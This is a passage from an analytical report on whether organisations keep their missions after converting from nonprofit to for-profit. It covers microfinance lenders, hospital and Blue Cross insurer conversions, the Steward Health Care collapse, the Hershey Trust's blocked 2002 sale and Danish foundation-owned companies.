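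Fast growth fits the facts better than high interest rates alone. Roodman pointed out that the state's government was outraged at lenders that charged more than 30%, whereas Compartamos was charging 85% before tax when it sold its shares. SKS grew from about 200,000 members in 2006 to nearly 7 million in 2010, and several competitors were lending in the same villages, so families could take a new loan to repay an old one. Loan officers had little time to find out how much their customers already owed.

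Nonprofit lenders can also expand too fast. Moroccan law required microcredit lenders to be nonprofit associations, yet they grew very quickly in the mid-2000s. By 2009 so many borrowers had fallen behind on their loans that a competitor had to take over Zakoura, one of the largest lenders. Compartamos, by contrast, grew by 46% a year as a company without a collapse in repayment.

The for-profit form still contributed to the Indian crisis, because it brought in much of the money for growth and rewarded the people who achieved that growth. A charity that depends on grants and loans would have struggled to add nearly 7 million members in four years. SKS's investors stood to gain most if it kept expanding until the share sale, while much of the harm from lending too much would fall on borrowers and on whoever owned the shares afterwards.

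## Do patients and policyholders fare worse when hospitals and insurers become for-profit?

Some patients and policyholders do fare worse. After Blue Cross insurers became for-profit, premiums rose in places where the insurer already had a large share of the market. Studies of hospitals disagree. One found a sharp but temporary rise in deaths after conversion, while a much larger one found no rise. Newer work suggests that conversion is most likely to hurt people whose care is unprofitable, such as poor patients who depend on emergency rooms.

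Researchers have more detailed data here than in microfinance, because two American government programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, keep records on individual patients. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid covers people with low incomes.

### How a hospital or insurer converts

A for-profit buyer of a nonprofit hospital buys the buildings, equipment and business from the charity that runs it. The charity uses the proceeds to pay off its debts and pension obligations. Any money left over must stay in charitable use, and it usually goes to endow a new foundation that makes health grants in the same area.

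The Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, local nonprofit insurers that developed in the 1930s, often became companies with shares instead, and a foundation received the shares or the money from selling them. States had exempted these plans from taxes and, in return, expected them to cover people other insurers refused.

Selection effects are a serious problem in studies of conversions, because hospitals usually become for-profit when they are running out of money. If care improves afterward, the reason may be that the buyer paid for repairs, which a rich nonprofit owner could also have done, rather than for-profit ownership itself.

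### Deaths after conversion

*Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) links a national survey of elderly Americans to Medicare records of 73,503 hospital admissions between 1984 and 1995. The survey recorded people's health and whether they could manage tasks such as bathing. The admissions were to 3,645 hospitals, of which 133 changed from nonprofit or government ownership to for-profit.

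The researchers compared patients admitted around the time of a conversion with patients admitted at least five years before it. They adjusted for age, illness, disability and national trends. Their main comparison was within each hospital, and they also ran a looser one within each local area:

| When the patient was admitted | Died within a year | Adjusted change, same hospital (points) | Adjusted change, same area (points) |
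|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more years before conversion | 24.8% | – | – |
| 3–4 years before | 29.4% | −0.1 | +3.2 |
| 1–2 years before | 26.6% | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| Year of conversion | 24.8% | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| 1–2 years after | 38.7% | +9.2 | +11.7 |
| 3 or more years after | 33.2% | +0.1 | +5.2 |

Death rates were not climbing before the conversions, so the later rise doesn't seem to continue an earlier trend. The rise also coincided with staff losses. Wages fell steeply in the year of conversion, by more than employment did, which suggests that the most skilled people left. Employment was lowest one to two years after conversion, then recovered slightly. Operating margins were eventually about 6 percentage points higher than they had been at least five years before conversion.

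Picone and colleagues think the new managers cut too deeply and relented when they saw the results. The 81 hospitals that moved from for-profit to nonprofit or government ownership showed no such rise in deaths, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that any change of owner temporarily disrupts a hospital.

The study's results fit Glaeser and Shleifer's prediction that an owner who can keep the savings will cut quality that outsiders cannot verify. A death on the ward is easier to blame on the hospital than a death eight months later. In the same-hospital comparison, death rates rose at 30 days, six months and one year, but only the one-year rise was statistically significant.

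However, the nine-point increase is very large and rests on little data. Only about 200 of the admissions took place one to two years after a hospital became for-profit, and the figures are consistent with a rise of anywhere from about 2 to 17 points. The researchers checked whether the hospitals had begun to admit sicker patients and found only small changes in the illnesses they could measure, but these patients could easily have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

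Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha published a reassuring study in 2014 of 237 hospitals that became for-profit. They matched each with up to three nonprofits of similar size, location and teaching status, and followed both groups from 2002 to 2010, according to Times Republican's *From non-profit to for-profit* (2016). The converting hospitals treated about 1.8 million Medicare patients and the 631 nonprofits about 4.8 million. *Hospital for profit conversion no impact on quality of care*, a summary of the findings, reports that total margins improved by 2.2 points at the converting hospitals and 0.4 at the nonprofits. Both groups got better at giving the recommended treatments for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, by 6.0 points at the converting hospitals and 5.6 at the nonprofits.

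Death rates did not change relative to the comparison hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds* reported that the proportion of patients on Medicaid and the proportion who were Black or Hispanic did not change either. Joynt and her colleagues also found no sign that the buyers' money had improved care, as for-profit chains often promise it will. Jha told the Harvard Gazette, in *Hospitals converting to for profit status show better financial health* (2014), that ownership was "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

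Joynt's team studied 1.8 million patients, so it would almost certainly have detected a rise in deaths anywhere near as large as the one Picone and colleagues reported. Either the earlier result was partly chance or something changed between the two periods. One change was that Medicare began publishing hospitals' scores on recommended treatments in 2005, including the scores Joynt's team used. If for-profit owners cut mainly what nobody checks, a study of published scores is unlikely to detect the harm.

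Another weakness is that the converting hospitals were struggling but were not matched with comparison hospitals on finances, so some of the improvement in their margins may have happened anyway. New money could also have improved care while a stronger profit motive worsened it, leaving little net change. That would be good news for a town deciding whether to sell a failing hospital, but it would not show that ownership makes no difference.

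The effect of conversion can depend on which outcome is measured. A third study, *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan, 2002), used a national sample of discharge records and found that conversion to for-profit ownership had no effect on deaths in hospital, but that pneumonia complications became more common.

### When the buyer is a private-equity fund

Private-equity funds buy companies with their investors' money and large loans, which the purchased company usually has to repay. They typically sell within three to seven years, so they have less to lose than a long-term owner if the company's reputation declines slowly.

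*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compares 51 hospitals bought by private-equity funds with 259 similar hospitals that were not. It covers every stay at these hospitals paid for by traditional Medicare between 2009 and 2019, nearly 5 million stays, for up to three years before and after the purchase. It counts complications that patients developed in hospital and that good care should mostly prevent.

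These complications rose by 25% relative to the comparison hospitals. Falls rose by 27%, and bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into a large vein) rose by 38%, even though the purchased hospitals inserted 16% fewer lines. Infections after surgery doubled, but there were too few operations to rule out chance. Hospitals have no financial reason to exaggerate these figures, since Medicare pays less to hospitals with bad records.

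The harm was small in absolute terms. Before the purchase, there were about 18 complications per 10,000 stays. The purchase added between 4 and 5, or roughly one for every 2,200 stays. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but the purchased hospitals were treating somewhat younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere, and the difference in deaths had disappeared by 30 days after discharge.

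*Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, a 2022 study of more than 21 million Medicare patients, found results more favorable to private equity. After a private-equity purchase, heart-attack patients were 1.4 percentage points less likely to die within 30 days, and there was no significant change for the other four conditions. Kannan and colleagues suspect that the hospitals were admitting healthier patients. They may be right, but it's also possible that some hospitals got better at treating heart attacks while neglecting falls and infections.

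Neither study measures the effect of losing nonprofit status. Kannan and colleagues did not limit their sample to nonprofits, and they matched hospitals by prior ownership type, so they compared private equity with other owners of any kind. *The Government Built It, and the Private Sector Came*, a 2025 article, notes that private equity funds also more often target hospitals in good financial health. A buyer can improve a failing hospital just by keeping it supplied, but cuts can do more harm at a sound one.

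Two recent studies extend this work to other patients. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, compared 66 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 290 others and found that the acquired hospitals' share of local Medicaid births fell by 12%. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in how often Medicare patients were hospitalized after private equity firms bought their family doctors' practices. These patients can switch doctors fairly easily, which may limit how much an owner can let care worsen without losing them.

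### Care that loses money

A hospital can keep its death rate steady and still abandon part of its mission by treating fewer people who cannot pay. Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, studied 5,064 American hospitals between 1991 and 2019, of which 509 became for-profit. Because failing hospitals are the ones that convert, they used differences in state law to separate the effects of converting from those of already failing. Some states require official approval, which makes conversion harder, and hospitals there convert less often.

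In a simplified example with invented numbers, 10% of hospitals convert in lenient states and 5% in strict ones, and average emergency room spending is 1% lower in the lenient states. If the law affects spending only by allowing conversions, the extra 5% of hospitals must account for the whole difference, so conversion must have cut their emergency room spending by about 20%. The calculation multiplies the gap between states, and any error in it, by 20.

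Herpfer and colleagues found that conversion led hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms, treat fewer Medicaid patients, and perform more profitable surgery. The hospitals also had fewer social workers and fewer of the intensive-care beds that trauma and psychiatric patients use. Patients were less satisfied, and emergency visits rose at nearby nonprofits, which apparently took in the people the converted hospitals no longer served. People with business degrees replaced doctors on the converted hospitals' boards.

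The researchers made a serious effort to test their assumption. The approval laws had no effect on conversions in the opposite direction or on ordinary mergers, and states did not seem to pass them in response to a weak economy or a wave of conversions. The assumption is still open to doubt because officials who approve a sale often attach conditions, such as keeping an emergency room open. Strict laws may therefore affect both how many hospitals convert and the care at those that do, and the estimates would then mix the two effects.

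These findings contradict Joynt's on Medicaid patients, partly because the studies used different methods. Joynt's team compared all converting hospitals with their matches. Herpfer and colleagues in effect measured only conversions that happened because the law was lenient, and those hospitals may have been less desperate. Herpfer told the Darden School of Business, where he teaches, that earlier research had let people on both sides find data to confirm their existing views.

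Herpfer and colleagues' most surprising result is that conversion did not make hospitals more profitable overall, because they had to pay taxes and lost public support. Picone's and Joynt's teams, by contrast, found higher margins. If Herpfer and colleagues are right, the public had been paying for the unprofitable services through the tax exemption, and the hospitals cut the services they had needed to provide to keep it.

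### Do hospitals that stay nonprofit behave any better?

Nonprofit hospitals often give no more free care than for-profit ones and show no more restraint on prices, though we would expect both if the legal form protected their mission. Ge Bai and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2021 that nonprofit hospitals spent $2.30 of every $100 in expenses on charity care in 2018, compared with $3.80 at for-profit hospitals and $4.10 at government ones. Location explains some of this gap, since for-profit chains are concentrated in southern states where more people have no insurance. Even so, a tax exemption meant to support charity should lead nonprofit hospitals to spend visibly more on it than for-profit ones.

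Nonprofit hospitals also respond to financial incentives much as for-profits do. When a change in California's payment rules made some patients more profitable, private nonprofit hospitals reacted in much the same way as for-profit ones, according to a 2000 study by Mark Duggan that Herpfer and colleagues cite. Nonprofits have also copied for-profit hospitals' ways of getting more money from Medicare, usually a few years later.

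The Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2007 that Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, a nonprofit system near Chicago, had used the market power it gained by merging with another nonprofit to raise the prices it charged insurers. In 2024 Providence, a Catholic system that was founded by nuns and has remained nonprofit, agreed to refund or cancel nearly $158 million in bills after Washington State's attorney general accused it of charging patients who qualified for free or discounted care.

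Weak boards may be part of the explanation. Drexel LeBow's *Control Without Ownership* summarizes research by Katharina Lewellen, Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios, who found that directors of nonprofit hospitals are less likely than for-profit directors to receive retainers, and that the retainers they do receive are much smaller. This gives them less financial reason to monitor managers.

Much of what hospitals do depends on who pays them and who competes with them. Nonprofit status seems to matter most when it comes with a specific rule. A hospital that must provide community services to keep its tax exemption has a reason to provide them even if its board is inattentive. The exemption sets no minimum amount of free care, which may be why nonprofits give so little of it.

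### What Blue Cross customers paid

In *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, Dafny (2019) studied Blue Cross plans that became for-profit in 28 local markets across 11 states. She compared what employers paid for insurance before and after the conversions, using other markets to account for the general rise in premiums.

On average, conversion made no clear difference. But premiums rose where the converting plan had a large share of the market. An earlier version of the study by Dafny and Subramaniam Ramanarayanan, which The Incidental Economist quotes in *For vs not for profit insurers*, put the increase at about 13% where the plan had more than a fifth of the market, and at roughly zero elsewhere. In the results for a wider set of 47 states, in Dafny's online appendix, the changes come to roughly these percentages of the average premium:

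| | Converting plan had a small share | Converting plan had a large share |
|---|---|---|
| All insurers | −2% | +10% |
| Blue Cross | +3% | +15% |
| Rival insurers | −3% | +10% |

None of the changes in the small-share column is statistically significant. In the large-share markets, the increase grew from about 2% in the year of conversion to more than 12% three or more years later.

Market share matters because a dominant insurer can raise its prices and keep most of its customers, while a small one would lose them, whoever owned it. The nonprofit plans had apparently kept prices lower than they could have, and their new shareholders had no reason to continue. Rivals could then raise their own prices because they no longer faced a cheaper competitor. The increases applied to employers that bought insurance outright. Dafny found no clear change for employers that paid their workers' medical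 bills themselves and hired an insurer only to process claims, as large employers often do.

Policyholders do not appear to have received better insurance for the higher premiums. Dafny looked at which plans employees chose when their employers offered several, after allowing for price. Employees did not value the converted plans more after the conversion, and if anything they valued them less, though the estimates are very imprecise. Rivals that had not converted also raised their prices, which is further evidence against improved quality as the explanation.

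Most of the evidence comes from one company, which is the study's main weakness. By 2001 Anthem held the Blue Cross plans in eight of the 11 states. Anthem was a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, until that year, when it gave them shares and became a listed company. Dafny's result holds when she leaves out any single state, but at least seven Anthem states remain in the sample each time. If Anthem adopted a more aggressive pricing strategy around 2001 for some other reason, Dafny could have mistaken the effect of that strategy for the effect of conversion.

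The appendix also breaks the results down by type of conversion. Premiums did not change when nonprofit plans became mutuals, but rose when mutuals became shareholder-owned. Plans that went straight from nonprofit to for-profit showed no increase, though there were too few to conclude much. The arrival of shareholders therefore seems to have raised prices, and mutuals may have restrained prices about as well as nonprofits did.

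Higher premiums did not leave more people uninsured. Lieber (2017), in *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?*, found that people were 1.4 percentage points more likely to have insurance five years after a Blue Cross conversion. Some of the increase may have been public insurance, since Medicaid enrolment rose by about 1.2 points in Dafny's wider sample. In that case, taxpayers would have paid part of the cost.

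Both economists found signs that the converted plans were avoiding sick customers, which was legal at the time. In Dafny's data, the share of premiums that rivals spent on medical care rose by about 3 percentage points, as it would if sicker people had moved to them. This is the clearest case of drift in the insurance evidence, because the states had given Blue Cross its tax exemption so that it would cover people whom other insurers refused.

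### Did the new foundations carry on the old purpose?

Susan Niggel and William Brandon counted about 300 charitable foundations created through the sale or conversion of nonprofit hospitals and insurers. Together, the foundations held about $26 billion in assets in 2010.

Charities sometimes received the money only after a dispute. Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary in 1993 and at first offered nothing to charity. After public protests and pressure from the state regulator, two health foundations received more than $3 billion in 1996. One of them, the California Endowment, has since spent heavily on helping people enrol in health insurance, which is arguably closer to Blue Cross's original purpose than anything the insurer still does.

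In other states, the proceeds went to uses less connected to the people the plan had served. When New York's Empire Blue Cross converted in 2002, the state legislature took 95% of the proceeds, largely to fund raises for health workers, and left 5% for a foundation. The state's highest court upheld this in 2005. Wisconsin's Blue Cross gave its proceeds to two medical schools. Both uses relate to health, but neither helps sick people whom no insurer will cover.

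Even a foundation that keeps to its mission gives away little compared with the revenue of the business it came from. Suppose an insurer that collects $2 billion a year in premiums converts and leaves behind a foundation with $1 billion, which gives away 5% of its assets, or $50 million, each year. A 10% rise in premiums would cost the insurer's customers $200 million a year, and rivals' customers would also pay more. The share price would partly reflect what customers were expected to pay, as at Compartamos, so customers would in effect be financing the foundation.

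The bargain may still have been a good one where a plan was too small to raise its prices or a hospital was already behaving like a business, since the public would have gained a foundation and lost very little. Finding out would require comparing the foundations' results with what patients and policyholders lost, which none of the conversion studies described here attempts.

### Caritas Christi and Steward

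The sale of a hospital group in financial trouble may leave nothing for a foundation, so the state has to rely on the buyer's promises. Caritas Christi was a Catholic nonprofit with six hospitals in eastern Massachusetts. In 2010 it agreed to sell them to Steward Health Care, a new company owned by the private-equity firm Cerberus.

Attorney General Martha Coakley had to review the sale. Her office wrote that it had no evidence that the state's existing for-profit hospitals had failed their communities, as Eagle Tribune's *Could have predicted Steward downfall started with former AG* (2024) later recalled. She approved it after five months of negotiation, and it closed in November. Healthcare Finance News' *Massachusetts AG OKs Caritas Christi deal with provisions* lists the main terms, which required Steward to:

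- keep about 12,000 jobs
- fully fund the pensions of about 13,000 current and former employees
- pay off roughly $475 million in debt, including the pension liability
- invest at least $400 million in the hospitals within four years.

Other conditions barred Steward for three years from closing or selling the hospitals, listing its shares, or borrowing money to pay dividends, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Statement of Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010). The ban on closures could run for five years, depending on financial performance, as the Dorchester Reporter explained in *Coakley gives approval to Caritas deal*. The state would monitor Steward for five years.

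While these conditions were in force, all six hospitals stayed open and employees' pensions had a source of funding they had previously lacked. That is an achievement for a group with such large debts, and some of the hospitals might have closed sooner under their old owner.

Steward's separate agreement to keep Quincy Medical Center open was less effective. When Steward bought the hospital in 2011, it agreed to keep it open for ten years unless the hospital's finances were poor, and to give 18 months' notice of any closure. In 2014 it announced the closure with less than 60 days' notice, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Steward's closure of Quincy Medical Center may violate agreement*. The contract set no penalty for a breach, and the board of trustees that had negotiated it no longer existed, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Steward rules*. Attorney General Martha Coakley settled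 for keeping an emergency room open until the end of 2015, with fines of up to $30,000 a month if Steward closed it sooner, The Boston Globe reported in *MA attorney general requires Steward to maintain Quincy emergency room* (2015).

The attorney general's office published its last monitoring reports on December 30, 2015. Nine months later, Steward sold its hospital buildings to a property company, Medical Properties Trust, in a deal worth $1.25 billion, and began paying rent on them. Part of the money went to Cerberus as a dividend, and part helped Steward expand into other states. Cerberus gave up its stake in 2020, after reportedly making a profit of about $800 million.

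Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. That August it closed Carney Hospital in Boston, one of the original six Caritas hospitals, and Nashoba Valley Medical Center, which it had bought later. The *Steward Bankruptcy Court Letter* (2024) warned that without Nashoba's emergency room, ambulances would take longer to reach people and neighbouring hospitals could not absorb the patients. More than 400 people had attended a public hearing about the closure. Of the other five Caritas hospitals, Norwood had been closed since a flood in 2020, and four went to nonprofit owners, one after the state seized it.

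For-profit ownership alone didn't bankrupt Steward. Nonprofit hospitals fail too, and a nonprofit could also have sold its buildings and rented them back. But it would have had to keep the proceeds in charitable use, while Cerberus could take its share in cash and leave the hospitals to pay the rent. The three-year ban on debt-funded dividends had addressed almost exactly this danger, but it expired in 2013. Private-equity funds commonly hold a company for three to seven years, so waiting for the ban to expire was little burden for Cerberus.

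Rhode Island's experience suggests that officials can enforce every condition of a hospital sale and still miss the risk that the buyer will fail financially. In 2014 the state approved the sale of two hospitals to the for-profit chain Prospect Medical Holdings and hired an independent monitor, who concluded that Prospect had met its commitments to invest, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office. Prospect went bankrupt in January 2025. The state had added a financial safeguard in 2021, when Prospect's private-equity owner wanted to leave and the attorney general made his approval conditional on $80 million in escrow to support the hospitals.

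In January 2025, Massachusetts changed its law to stop licensing acute-care hospitals that rent their main campus from a property trust, with an exception for existing leases. Unlike the conditions on Steward, this rule has no end date, and a hospital that breaks it can lose its licence.

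## Does ownership by a charitable trust or foundation protect a mission?

A charity that owns a company can prevent a takeover for generations, but ownership does much less to ensure that the charity uses its wealth well. The Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania still controls the chocolate maker that its founder gave it in 1918, but the school it funds has grown far more slowly than the trust's fortune. In Denmark, where foundations own many large companies, those companies have more stable owners and less debt than others. But researchers there have mostly studied the businesses, so they can say little about whether the foundations kept to their charitable purposes.

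The health foundations created when American nonprofit hospitals and insurers became for-profit had money but no power over the business. The Hershey Trust has both, so it is a better test of what a charitable owner does with a company.

### How a school came to control a chocolate company

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine had no children. In 1909 they set up a boarding school for orphan boys near his chocolate factory and the town he was building around it. Their deed of trust reserved the trust's income for the school. In 1918, three years after Catherine died, Milton gave the trust almost everything he owned, including company shares worth $60 million.

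Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, describe how the Hershey trust is governed. A firm called the Hershey Trust Company manages the trust's assets as trustee, and the school's managers come from that firm's board. Milton Hershey left the firm's shares to the trust, so the trust owns its own trustee and no outsider can vote the directors out. The trust also controls the chocolate company, which is publicly traded. In 2002 the trust owned 32% of the chocolate company's shares but held 77% of the votes because the company had dual-class shares.

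Milton Hershey's deed fixed the school's purpose but did not require the trust to keep the chocolate company. It left that decision to the trustees, who have "full power and authority" over investments, though they may spend only the income on running the school and must preserve the capital.

The school's dependence on dividends affected how managers ran the business. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor worried that swings in the price of cocoa would endanger the orphans' income. He rationed the company's products and ordered silos to store a huge reserve of beans instead of building factories to meet booming demand. By the 1970s the company had fallen behind its rival Mars, and then became more commercial.

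### The sale that failed

By 2002 the trust was worth $5.8 billion, and 57% of that was Hershey stock. Enron's collapse had reminded the trustees of the risk of depending on one company, and the state attorney general's office had reportedly urged them to diversify. On July 25 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that they planned to sell control of Hershey.

The company's chief executive opposed the plan, and residents held rallies against it. Mike Fisher, the attorney general, who was running for governor, also opposed it. In August he asked the Orphans' Court, the county court that supervises trusts, to require its approval for any sale. On September 4 Judge Warren Morgan barred the trustees from committing to a sale while he considered the request.

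Two serious bids arrived that month. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion in cash and stock, about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion, or about $75 a share. On September 17, after ten hours of discussion, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject both.

The appeal court upheld the injunction the next day by four votes to one. Colins (2002), in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, considered only whether Morgan had reasonable grounds for pausing the sale, and left open whether an attorney general may stop an otherwise lawful sale to protect the public. Just Food reported that the trustees then promised not to sell control without the Orphans' Court's approval.

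In November Fisher announced that ten trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale, and that four new trustees, all from central Pennsylvania, would join the board. That month the governor also signed a law requiring charitable trustees to consider how their investment decisions affect a community that depends on a business they own. A charity that received control of a listed company from its founder must now notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary, either to keep the company viable and prevent a serious loss to the trust, or to avoid harm to the charitable purpose.

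In 2002, politicians and a court therefore turned the trust's control of the company into a mission lock that the founder had not asked for.

### What stopping the sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study to estimate how much the news about the sale changed the company's value. This method compares a share's movement on a given day with the movement one would have expected from the market as a whole. They first measured how Hershey's shares had followed the S&P 500 index over the 100 trading days before the news, which gave them the formula

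expected return = *λ* + *φ* × market return,

where *λ* is the share's usual daily drift and *φ* is its usual sensitivity to the market. The difference between the actual and expected return is the abnormal return, which they attribute to the news.

| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | The plan to sell becomes public | +25.3% | −0.2% | +25.5% |
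| September 4 | Morgan blocks a sale | −4.1% | +0.6% | −4.7% |
| September 18 | Investors learn that the trustees have given up | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

(The last row does not quite add up because of rounding.)

Because a study of one share on a few days could easily mistake ordinary volatility for the effect of news, Klick and Sitkoff also calculated Hershey's abnormal returns on 600 randomly chosen days. The movements on July 25 and September 18 were still far outside the normal range, but the fall on the day of the injunction was no longer statistically significant. Cadbury, Tootsie Roll and the food company ConAgra also rose unusually on July 25, which suggests something else helped food shares that day. Allowing for this reduces Hershey's abnormal gain to 22.6%.

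They conclude that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including $850 million belonging to the trust. But they applied the 25.5% to the company's value after the shares had already risen, so both figures are higher than their evidence supports. Hershey had about 137 million shares and each gained $15.80, so the increase was about $2.2 billion. The trust's part of that was about $700 million, or roughly $620 million after the adjustment for other food companies.

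Klick and Sitkoff think the jump measures how badly the trustees had supervised Hershey. They argue that competent trustees with 77% of the votes would already have made the managers do whatever a buyer would do. But the share price alone does not show this, because buyers often pay 20% to 40% more than the market price even for companies that have no charitable owner, partly because they expect savings from combining two businesses. Closer supervision could not have produced those savings.

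The estimate supports Klick and Sitkoff's claim about the trust much better than their claim that the whole amount was a loss to society. The school would have gained from a higher price whether the buyer offered it because it could run Hershey better or because it was overconfident. But if Wrigley had overpaid, its own shareholders would have borne the loss, and if it had saved money by closing a factory, some of the gain would have come at the workers' expense.

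The shares took about a year to return to their level during the sale period, as other chocolate companies' shares also rose. The trustees' decision was still costly, because they could have invested Wrigley's cash elsewhere and benefited from a rising market with less risk.

### The case for the town

Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of Hershey, told the court that a buyer would try to save money by cutting duplicated jobs and closing less efficient factories. He expected it to start with the main plant in Hershey, which was nearly a hundred years old. August Memmi, a supervisor in the township that includes Hershey, later told Florida Trend's *Business Beat* that residents would also lose part of their identity, because their parents and grandparents had worked for Milton Hershey.

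Morgan thought the founder would have cared about this too. Milton Hershey had built the town's bank, hospital and theatre and set up separate charities for its residents. For decades the trustees had all lived nearby, but by 2002 only four of the 17 did. Morgan also stressed that a sale could not be undone, while a delay would do little harm.

The town's best argument was that the school did not need the money. In 1999 the trustees had told Morgan's court that the trust's accumulated income, about $750 million, was more than the school would ever need. They asked to spend some of it on a research institute for needy children, but Morgan refused because the deed did not allow it. In 2002 they wanted to put the town's main employer at risk to protect money they had said the school could not use.

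The trustees replied that the deed named the school as the only beneficiary and that a prudent investor diversifies. Judge Pellegrini, dissenting from the appeal ruling, objected that the attorney general was making himself a joint manager of the trust. He thought nobody could judge the harm to the town before seeing the terms of an actual sale. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* adds that the founder had more than once considered selling the company, which makes it less likely that he saw the company and the school as inseparable.

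More money could also have helped more children. The deed gives preference to children from three nearby counties but allows the school to admit children from anywhere in the country. It is doubtful that the trustees would have used the proceeds this way, though, given how little they had expanded the school with the money they already had.

Fisher claimed in television advertisements that he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs. Even if he had, the trust gave up about $117,000 per job to protect the town. The loss fell on needy children, who had no vote in the matter.

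Local control did not save all the jobs either. In 2007 the Hershey Company announced plant closings and layoffs in the United States and a new factory in Mexico. In 2012 it stopped making chocolate at the old plant Zimmerman had worried about, though it expanded a newer one nearby. Wrigley might have cut more, since its promise to keep the factories open might have been as weak as Steward's promise about Quincy Medical Center. But a charitable owner that wants dividends has some of the same reasons to close an old factory as any other owner.

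### School, company or trustees?

The Hershey arrangement has had different effects on the three things it could protect: the school's purpose, the trust's control of the company and the trustees' own position.

The school's purpose has survived well. The original deed limited admission to poor, healthy, white boys whose fathers had died. The school later admitted children who had lost their mothers, then children of other races, and finally girls and children whose parents were alive but could not care for them adequately. These changes look like adaptation rather than drift, because someone who cared about needy children could have wanted all of them. The courts have usually refused to let the trust spend its money on other purposes. They made one large exception in 1963, when they let it give $50 million to build a medical centre in Hershey.

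The trust has been much less successful at turning its growing wealth into places at the school. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charity and Children Suffer as Hershey's Board Fends Off Lucrative Merger Bid* reports that the trust had just under $200 million and served 1,600 children in 1970. By about 2016, it had added nearly $12 billion but only 400 children.

The rule against spending capital is part of the explanation. According to Klick and Sitkoff's figures, the trust earned about $140 million in interest and dividends in 2005 on assets of $8.8 billion, or 1.6%. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would have been roughly $440 million, but the trust is exempt because the tax code classifies it as an organization that supports a school. Hershey shares also pay fairly low dividends, so keeping so much of the fortune in them limited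 what the school could spend even as their price rose.

But the trustees had not spent all the income they had, either, and the school served no more children in 2005 than it had in 1963. A boarding school has good reasons not to expand too quickly, especially if small groups of children live with a married couple who look after them, but these reasons can hardly explain why enrollment was no higher after 42 years.

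The school has since grown to about 2,000 pupils, and in 2020 the Orphans' Court let it commit $350 million to as many as six free centres for younger children. The first opened in 2023. This is a substantial expansion, but the endowment had reached about $17 billion by 2021, more than $8 million for each pupil at the boarding school. The trust has not drifted towards private profit and still spends its money on the children it was meant to serve, but its work is small in scale relative to its wealth.

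Control of the company has been the easiest thing to protect. Fortune (2016) reports that the trust also blocked a deal with Cadbury in 2007 and stopped Hershey from bidding for Cadbury in 2010. The snack maker Mondelez offered about $23 billion for Hershey in 2016 and promised to adopt the Hershey name, but Hershey's board turned it down and Mondelez withdrew two months later. Mondelez approached Hershey again in December 2024, and the trust reportedly rejected the offer as too low. This suggests the trustees might sell at a higher price, although the 2002 law would give an attorney general a strong means of stopping them.

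The trust has since become more dependent on the company, despite the risk that prompted the attempted sale. Hershey shares made up 57% of its assets in 2002 and more than two-thirds of its investments by 2016, according to a second Fortune (2016) article.

The arrangement protects the trustees from lawsuits by the people with most reason to complain about them. In 2006 Pennsylvania's highest court confirmed that the school's alumni association could not sue them for breaching the trust. The attorney general can sue, and successive attorneys general have reached several settlements over trustees' conduct. A 2002 settlement dealt with the alumni's accusations of conflicts of interest. Another, in 2013, followed an investigation into the trust's purchase of a struggling local golf course for $12 million, well above its appraised value. The attorney general's office found no violation of the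 law but required tighter rules on conflicts of interest and trustees' pay and expenses.

The trouble continued after those reforms. In 2016 the trust dismissed its executive vice president, who had pleaded guilty to wire fraud over campaign contributions. It also dismissed its chief compliance officer after someone leaked his letter about feuding among the trustees. A new agreement with the attorney general that summer limited trustees' terms and pay, and required several long-serving trustees to leave.

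These interventions corrected some abuses, but the attorney general's other interests can conflict with the school's. In 2002 Fisher pushed out the trustees who had tried hardest to reduce the school's financial risk. An elected official will usually find it easier to defend a town's jobs than to demand school places for poor children who may live in another state.

### What Danish foundations do with their companies

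Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies for statistical comparisons, which makes it a better basis for judging charitable owners in general than one American trust with an unusual tax exemption. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) studied 394 of these companies between 2003 and 2012, leaving out financial firms and very small ones. It compared them with about 50,000 other companies a year, and separately with large companies and with family companies.

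The researchers excluded foundations that put their charitable work ahead of their business. Most of the foundations they kept have charters that make preserving the company a leading aim, often alongside giving money away. The Hershey Trust is a different kind of owner because it exists to benefit a school and may sell its company if the law allows. The foundations behind Mozilla and OpenAI also have purposes beyond preserving a business. The Danish results are therefore strong evidence about owners that aim to preserve a company, but weaker evidence about owners that aim to use one for another purpose.

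After adjusting for size, industry and profitability, Thomsen and colleagues found these differences at companies that had made a profit the year before:

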